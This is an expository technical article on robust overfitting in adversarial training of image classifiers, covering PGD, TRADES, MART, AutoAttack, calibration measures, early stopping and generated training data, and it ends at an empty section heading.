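# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and the growth of overconfidence

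## Adversarial training, confidence and calibration

Adversarial training trains a neural network, most often an image classifier, to classify inputs correctly even when someone has deliberately altered them to cause errors. The network trains on altered copies of its training images instead of the originals. The method works up to a point, but late in training the network often gets worse at classifying attacked images from outside the training set, even as it fits the attacked training images more closely and more confidently. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this decline robust overfitting. Determining whether the growing confidence causes the decline or only accompanies it requires exact definitions of attack, confidence and calibration, which is the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right.

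### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only very slightly from an ordinary one. More exactly, if the classifier assigns an image $x$ to its correct class $y$, an adversarial example for $x$ is any valid image that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, under a chosen distance measure, and that the classifier assigns to a class other than $y$.

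Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. On this dataset, the attacker can usually raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue intensities by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. A change of this size, about 3% of the scale, is hard to see, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values in the image at once, each in its most damaging direction. This limit applies to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Some experiments instead limit the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

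### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.67.

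Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. This loss compares the network's probabilities with a one-hot label, which gives the correct class all the probability and the others none. No finite logits can reach that target. If the first class in the example is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling every logit leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them.

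### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They posed it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

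where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation, the change to image $i$. The inner maximisation is the attack: find the permitted change that hurts most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack has produced. An image that comes out of the inner step during training is a training adversary, and the cross-entropy on adversarial examples is the robust loss.

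Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for every intensity the direction that raises the loss, and moves each intensity by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. It then cuts back any change that has passed the limit, and repeats:

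$$\tilde{\delta} = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \max\big(\min(\tilde{\delta}, \epsilon), -\epsilon\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), using a step size of 2 and a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They then updated the network's weights on the altered images. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step as large as the limit. When the limit was large, networks trained with FGSM fitted its narrow range of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

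An approximate attack appears to be good enough for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Danskin's theorem also says that the gradient taken at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. The case for the procedure is therefore empirical and rests on the steady fall in robust loss on the training images in practice.

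Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust error is the rest. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained wide network classified 87.3% of clean (unaltered) CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. More recent robust accuracy figures are somewhat higher. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports 85.11% accuracy on clean test images and 54.66% under twenty-step PGD for WRN-34-10, a common wide network, after standard adversarial training.

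### TRADES and MART

Two variants of the objective recur in the literature. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

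KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The design comes from splitting robust error into two parts: inputs the network gets wrong even without an attack, and inputs it gets right but that lie close enough to the border between classes for a permitted change to carry them across. A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a smaller network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.68% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 87.01% to 81.72%. TRADES also differs from Mądry's method in its training attack, which searches for the largest change in output and doesn't use the label.

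MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) concentrates the penalty on images that the network finds hard even without an attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, had trained a small network adversarially and picked out the 13% of training images that it misclassified in their clean form. When they retrained it and left those images unperturbed, robustness fell sharply. Doing the same with an equal number of correctly classified images cost little. Their loss for one image is

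$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\cdot\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The last factor is large when the network assigns low probability to the clean image's correct class. BCE here means boosted cross-entropy, which is the usual loss on the attacked image plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class.

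### Why AutoAttack is the better test

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures of PGD to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which the tester can choose badly. The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient depends on the network's confidence. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and in computer arithmetic it can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

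They demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. In the defence's original form, nearly all entries of the gradient vanished and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions, made the attack much more effective. So a very confident network can look robust to PGD when it isn't. In principle, the same effect could hide part of a decline in robustness that comes with rising confidence.

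Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. The network fails on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds.

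AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Mądry and colleagues' model fell from 47.04% to 44.04% and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%, while one defence on handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Adversarial training thus needed only modest corrections, whereas the accuracy of several other defences collapsed. AutoAttack does not guarantee that a model is robust, and its creators offered it as a minimum test. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack figure, and it covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

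### Calibration and its usual measure

If a well-calibrated network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, about 80 of them are correct. A network is overconfident on a set of inputs if its average confidence on them exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is below its accuracy.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, commonly 15 groups of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

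$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose that 100 predictions fall into two groups. The first has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 48 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The second has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 26 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. The network is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the direction of the error can't be determined from the ECE alone because the formula takes absolute values. Over all 100 predictions, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74. The difference of 0.04 is smaller than the ECE because the two errors partly cancel.

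A small ECE can also be misleading. A ten-class network that guesses at random with a confidence of about 0.1 is almost perfectly calibrated but useless, which is why *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) considers ECE together with accuracy and other scores. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as robust accuracy often is.

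Grabinski and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean the average confidence on wrong predictions alone. By that measure, the well-calibrated network with 100 predictions at 0.8 would score 0.8, since it makes each of its 20 mistakes with that confidence. A drop in their measure shows that a network makes its mistakes with less confidence, but not necessarily that its confidence has come closer to its accuracy.

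### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to fix poor calibration is temperature scaling, which leaves the trained network unchanged. It divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. One chooses the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data. When Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the ECE on test images fell from 16.53% to 1.26%.

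Temperature scaling preserves the order of the logits, so it does not change accuracy on clean or attacked inputs, and an image that fools the network at one temperature fools it at every other. Lowering a trained network's confidence this way therefore cannot restore lost robustness. If overconfidence does cause robust overfitting, it must do so during training, by affecting the weights. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives another reason to rescale networks before comparing them, because overall differences in confidence can hide other trends in their calibration.

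### Four sets of inputs

Statements about a network's confidence mean little until one knows which inputs they refer to. In adversarial training there are four sets to keep apart:

- Clean training inputs are the original training images.
- Training adversaries are the altered copies that the attack makes from them during adversarial training. The attack works against the current weights, so the copies change as the network does.
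- Clean test inputs are images that took no part in training.
- Attacked test inputs are adversarial examples made from test images, and they depend on the attack as well as on the network.

High confidence on training images is overconfidence only if it exceeds accuracy on those images. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, note that ordinary networks easily overfit their training data and reach confidences close to 100% on it. If accuracy on the training data is also close to 100%, the two match, but they differ on clean test images. Qin and colleagues divided the test images into ten equal groups by the size of the perturbation needed to change the prediction. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally widest for the images that were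 easiest to attack.

The same network can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial examples to expose overconfidence and opposite perturbations to expose underconfidence. Results can differ even between ordinary test sets, and whether adversarial training helps or harms calibration also depends on the networks compared, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). For illustration, if the 2026 network with 85% accuracy on clean test images and 55% under PGD had an average confidence of 70% on both, it would be underconfident on the clean images and overconfident on the attacked ones. Correcting its confidence would require a temperature below 1 for the clean images and above 1 for the attacked images, so no single temperature could correct both.

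## Early stopping and the discovery of robust overfitting

People usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving even after the network has fitted every training image. Rice and colleagues found that training this long harms adversarially trained networks. On all four datasets they tried, the network was most robust partway through training and had lost some of that robustness by the end.

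### The learning curve on CIFAR-10

Their main experiment repeated Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They generated the adversarial training images using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150.

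Shortly after the first learning-rate drop, robust test error fell to 43.2%. It then began to climb, even as robust training error kept falling, and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. On 10,000 test images, this rise of 8.2 percentage points means the network correctly classified about 820 fewer images under attack. Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so tracking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline in robustness.

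The test attack was the same ten-step PGD used in training, so an unfamiliar attack can't explain the decline. This distinguishes robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, in which PGD defeats an FGSM-trained network even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network resists PGD on the training images but increasingly fails against it on new ones. The two can occur separately. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

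The study recorded error rates and losses but did not measure confidence. The cross-entropy loss on adversarial examples from the training set kept falling, so the network was generally giving their correct classes higher probabilities. Confidence on the test set is harder to infer, because robust test loss could have risen through more mistakes, more confident mistakes or both, and error rates aren't enough to tell which.

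### Other datasets

The same pattern appeared on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits. "Best" in the table is the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
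| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet figures are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues started from publicly released networks that had already been through adversarial training and continued it. The robust error of the $\ell_\infty$ network fell at first, from 66.4% to 62.7%. Later the results became very noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%. These networks were getting worse at classification in general, whereas the CIFAR-10 network lost only its robustness.

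On SVHN, where training began at a lower learning rate of 0.01, robust test performance began to decline before the learning rate had dropped. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, robust test error was already rising after the ninth epoch. Robust overfitting therefore does not require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues suggest that the decline begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that training on SVHN started below it.

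### Learning-rate schedules and network size

On CIFAR-10 the decline begins soon after the first drop in the learning rate, which suggests that a gentler schedule might prevent it. Rice and colleagues tried four schedules on a pre-activation ResNet-18, a smaller network that they used for most of their comparisons. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs. Another held it at 0.1 for 100 epochs and then lowered it linearly to 0.01 over the next 50. A cosine schedule reduced it smoothly from 0.1 to zero, and a cyclic schedule raised it from zero to 0.2 and brought it back down.

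All four schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting appeared in every one. Their best checkpoints were also worse than the best checkpoint under the abrupt schedule, which suggests that the sudden drop in learning rate produces the brief low in robust error. Tuning the abrupt schedule helped only slightly. Lowering the rate to 0.006 at epoch 100, instead of 0.01, cut the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but robust error still rose afterward.

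Choosing a training schedule short enough to end before robust performance starts to decline is a form of early stopping. With FGSM training and a 50-epoch cyclic schedule, the final network had a robust error of 53.22%, about as good as the best checkpoint from 200 epochs of training. With fewer epochs the network was undertrained, and with more it overfitted.

Changing the size of the network did not remove the problem either. As the Wide ResNet grew wider, its final robust test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Very wide networks had lower robust error at both the best and final checkpoints, but at every width, training past the best checkpoint still raised the error. With a width factor of 20, the largest that Rice and colleagues could run, robust error was 41.8% at the best checkpoint and 48.8% at the final one.

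### Plain adversarial training against TRADES

Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between training methods, because each method's result depends on when its training stops. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally took as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Their paper describes a schedule of 100 epochs with the first drop in learning rate at epoch 75, but the public code stops training at epoch 76, one epoch after the drop and close to the point of lowest robust error.

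Rice and colleagues ran that code to the end of the longer, 200-epoch schedule. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 44.1%, in line with the published result, and by the end the error had risen to 50.6%. They then used Zhang and colleagues' 20-step PGD to attack the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training on a Wide ResNet. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the figure published for TRADES. With their own, somewhat stronger version of PGD, the errors were 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for TRADES.

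Both figures in this comparison come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, so both are slightly too high. The conclusion doesn't seem to depend on PGD, however. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42% for a network from Rice and colleagues. That is close to the 53.08% that Croce and Hein measured for TRADES, although the TRADES network was narrower.

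Rice and colleagues concluded from such comparisons that early stopping alone can match virtually all the gains reported for newer methods over plain adversarial training. The rerun is good evidence for this in the case of TRADES. TRADES is still useful because it also offers control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but a fair comparison has to evaluate every method at its best stopping point.

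### Early stopping as a procedure

Picking the best checkpoint on the test set uses information that should stay hidden until the final evaluation. A separate validation set avoids this. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and train adversarially on the other 49,000.
2. After each epoch, attack the 1,000 images with PGD, using the network's current weights, and record the robust error.
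3. Save a copy of the network whenever this error reaches a new low.
4. At the end of training, discard the final network and keep the saved copy.

Training can also end early, once the validation error has stopped improving for a set number of epochs, which saves computation as well.

With this procedure, Rice and colleagues obtained a ResNet-18 with a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. A validation set of 1,000 images is enough because overfitting raises the robust error by several points. At an error near 47%, sampling makes a measurement on 1,000 images uncertain by about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints but small enough to detect the rise from overfitting.

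The main drawback of early stopping is that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy often doesn't have the best clean accuracy. In eight of the twelve combinations of dataset, training method and norm in the study, clean error was 0.2 to 1.4 points lower at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint. For CIFAR-100 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, stopping early avoided a 6.7-point rise in robust error but reduced clean accuracy by 1.4 points. In the other four combinations, including both on ImageNet, clean error also rose late in training, so early stopping improved both robust and clean accuracy.

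Early stopping does not show what causes the decline in robust test accuracy. It restores the weights from before the later epochs, which undoes every effect of those epochs, including any growth in confidence. Early stopping could therefore improve the result whether overconfidence causes the decline or is only a side effect.

### Weight penalties, augmentation and unlabelled images

The usual remedies for overfitting should work on robust overfitting if it resembles other kinds. Rice and colleagues tested five of these remedies on the ResNet-18, each at the best setting they could find.

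| Method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty (weight decay) | 46.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 |

For early stopping, "final" refers to the checkpoint selected using the validation set. The gap for the $\ell_2$ penalty is the difference between the two errors beside it, because the paper's main table misprints the gap as 55.2. The final error for the $\ell_2$ penalty is also uncertain, because the appendix gives 51.4%, which would make the gap 5.0 points.

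The $\ell_1$ penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and the $\ell_2$ penalty adds a multiple of the sum of their squares. Weak penalties did not prevent robust overfitting. Strong ones removed the gap between training and test error, but only by preventing the network from fitting the training images well, and robust test error ended up worse. No setting in between did as well as stopping early.

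Cutout hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion. Both reduced the decline in robust accuracy. With cutout, robust test error still rose steadily after reaching its minimum, though it rose less with larger patches. With mixup, the error fluctuated but tended downwards, so part of the 2.8-point gap is probably noise. Neither method ended training with a lower error than early stopping, and combining them with early stopping brought little further improvement.

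Adding images reduced robust error much more than any other method. Rice and colleagues filled half of every training batch with images from a published set of 500,000 TinyImages photographs, which an ordinary classifier had already labeled, and the best robust error fell to 40.2%. The learning curve was fairly flat, but robust test error swung across a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch. The best checkpoint came from one of the good epochs, so the higher final error of 47.1% reflects these swings rather than severe overfitting. Saving the best checkpoint remained important even though performance did not steadily worsen.

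### Generated images

Researchers now often generate images because suitable real photographs are not always available. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For CIFAR-10, they used an existing model trained without external datasets, so the generated images did not draw on photographs from outside CIFAR-10. They trained Wide ResNet classifiers on these images for 400 epochs with TRADES and tested them with AutoAttack. The classifiers had the same depth and width factor as those in Rice and colleagues' main experiment.

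| Generated images | Best robust accuracy (%) | Last robust accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 | 91 |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 | 171 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 | 274 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 | 365 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 | 395 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 | +0.15 | 394 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 | −0.02 | 395 |

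"Best" means the accuracy at the epoch with the best validation result under PGD, so the last epoch can score slightly higher. As the number of generated images grows, the best epoch moves towards the end of training and the decline disappears. By 500,000 images, early stopping makes practically no difference.

More computation does not explain the result, because every epoch contained 50,000 images regardless of how many were available. In the runs with generated data, each epoch had 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. The runs differed in how often the network trained on each image. Over 400 epochs, a network with 50,000 generated images trained on each of them about 280 times on average, while a network with a million trained on each about 14 times. Without generated data, the network trained on every original 400 times, and robust accuracy ended nearly 60 points higher on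 the training images than on the test images. As the number of generated images increased, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images.

These results support the view that robust overfitting comes from fitting a limited set of training images too closely. They do not isolate the effect of confidence. A network that fits its adversarial training examples less closely is probably also less confident about them, but Wang and colleagues reported accuracy but not confidence.

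With enough data, longer training becomes useful again. Using 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, final robust accuracy was almost the same after 400 epochs (44.89%) and 800 epochs (44.58%). Image quality also matters. A million poor images, generated with only five denoising steps, gave a robust accuracy of 57.78%, while a million generated with twenty steps gave 63.35%. With a million good images, Cutout and several more elaborate forms of augmentation did not improve robust accuracy.

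### Robust overfitting in current training

Robust overfitting still appears when training uses only a dataset's original images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found it most robust at epoch 108. They also varied the perturbation limit between 2/255 and 8/255 and found that robustness declined more severely at larger limits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found the same pattern with a Wide ResNet. Its robust test accuracy started to fall rapidly when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, whereas the test accuracy of the same architecture under ordinary training fell only marginally.

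The decline can be avoided even without more data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the usual peak and fall in robustness for PGD training and compares it with BETA-AT, a method in which the attack and the network optimise separate objectives. The best and last checkpoints of BETA-AT performed about equally well. Its best checkpoint was only about as robust as those of the standard methods, so its advantage was that it kept its robustness as training continued.

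Early stopping has become routine. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows a benchmark procedure that attacks validation images with ten-step PGD after every epoch and uses the results to choose the checkpoint. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) distinguishes the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy from the final one. This practice makes robust overfitting easy to overlook, because a paper that reports only the selected checkpoint's accuracy doesn't show how accuracy changed afterwards.

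There is less direct evidence for large networks trained on large amounts of generated data. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, regard generated data as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. With 50 million generated images and an added training signal from the diffusion model's internal features, their vision transformer reached 72.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They also adapted pretrained networks to ImageNet, where four million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%. These comparisons give one accuracy per network, so they show that the data helped but not whether robustness had peaked earlier in training. The best-and-last figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that any decline would be small, but they come from a smaller network, and a larger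 one can fit more images closely.

It is also unclear whether robust overfitting occurs when adversarial training starts from a network pretrained in the ordinary, non-adversarial way. The ImageNet experiment of Rice and colleagues shows that a network can lose robustness when adversarial training continues for too long, but that network's earlier training was also adversarial. Researchers now often start from CLIP, which was pretrained in the ordinary way to match images with text. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes adversarial training of CLIP that checks robustness after every epoch and stops after ten epochs without improvement. This rule guards against a late decline in robustness, but its use isn't evidence that a decline would have occurred.

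*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a different kind of overfitting in CLIP models after adversarial training on ImageNet. Substituting the middle and deep layers step by step lowered both clean and robust accuracy on photographs of flowers, food and cars. The deeper layers had become too specialised in the objects in ImageNet. This failure to generalise to other datasets can occur even if robust accuracy on ImageNet's test images never falls during training.

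## Measuring the rise in confidence on training adversaries

The best and last checkpoints of a training run should differ in confidence as well as in robust accuracy. Cross-entropy rewards a network for becoming more confident even about training adversaries it already classifies correctly, and the last checkpoint has trained for longer. In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) proposed that this extra confidence is a potential cause of robust overfitting, defined a measure of it, and built a training method to reduce it.

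### Why cross-entropy keeps raising confidence

The cross-entropy loss on one example is $\ell = -\log p_y$, and its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the label's probability for class $k$. With a one-hot label, $q_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent therefore pushes the correct class's logit up in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and pushes each other logit down in proportion to that class's probability. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the three derivatives are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logits double, the derivatives shrink to −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02 but keep their signs. They all reach zero only when $p_y = 1$, which would take an infinite gap between the correct logit and the rest.

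A network can always move towards that limit by enlarging its logits. If it multiplies them all by a factor $s$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

When the network classifies the example correctly, $z_y$ is the largest logit, so it exceeds the weighted average in the sum. The rate is then negative for every $s$, so scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) warned that this can make a network too confident and cause overfitting, and proposed softer labels as a remedy.

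The same holds for training adversaries. If the correct class still has the highest logit after the attack, the network can lower its robust loss further by enlarging its logits.

### The effect on test loss and test accuracy

On a misclassified example, larger logits eventually increase the loss. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin $m$, the correct class's logit minus the other one:

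$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

A test input with a margin of −1 is misclassified with confidence 0.73 and has a loss of 1.31. Tripling the logits makes the margin −3. The network predicts the same wrong class, now with confidence 0.95, and the loss rises to 3.05.

Over a whole dataset, the effect of scaling the logits on the mean loss depends on the network's accuracy. Suppose every correctly classified example has a margin of 1 and every misclassified one a margin of −1. If accuracy is 95% on the training adversaries and 50% on attacked test inputs, tripling the logits cuts the mean training loss from 0.36 to 0.20 and raises the mean test loss from 0.81 to 1.55. The losses diverge, as they do in robust overfitting, even though no prediction changes.

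*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves something similar for linear classifiers. If a linear boundary can separate the training classes, gradient descent on this loss keeps enlarging the weights, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin. The average loss on new data then rises even as the error rate falls, so a rising validation loss is a poor reason to stop training.

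Larger logits can thus explain a rise in robust test loss. But like temperature scaling, they don't change accuracy, so they can't explain the 8.2-point rise in robust test error that Rice and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. High confidence isn't enough to make accuracy fall, either. Ordinary training also pushes logits to grow, usually without reducing test accuracy, and Grabinski and colleagues found that ordinary networks were more overconfident than adversarially trained ones, even on clean images.

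### Heatmaps of the best and last checkpoints

Zhang, Backes and Zhang first compared the best and last checkpoints from one run of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked the training and test images with ten-step PGD, using each checkpoint's own weights, and plotted the predictions as ten-by-ten heatmaps. Each row is a true class and each column a predicted class, so the row for cats shows the share of attacked cat images that the network labelled cat, dog and so on.

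On training adversaries, the last checkpoint's predictions were concentrated on the diagonal, where the predicted class is the true one. The best checkpoint's predictions were more spread out and looked more like its predictions on attacked test images. Zhang, Backes and Zhang took the concentration as a sign of overconfidence. They argue that a very confident network produces training adversaries that are too easy for it to classify, so it trains on few of the uncertain examples that attacks on test images produce.

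The heatmaps are weak evidence of a rise in confidence because they count predicted labels, not probabilities. A network that classified every training adversary correctly with 51% confidence would produce the same heatmap as one that did so with 99.9% confidence. The diagonal is the robust accuracy for each class, so the heatmaps confirm that the last checkpoint fits the training adversaries much better than the attacked test images, as the error curves already showed.

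The first number the researchers drew from the heatmaps, which they call "label-level variance", has the same limitation. It is the standard deviation of the ten entries in a row. If the network gets a share $a$ of a class right and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes, this equals $(a - 0.1)/3$, or 0.13 at 50% accuracy and 0.27 at 90%. It was higher for the last checkpoint, but the higher training accuracy would produce an increase on its own.

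### Adversarial certainty

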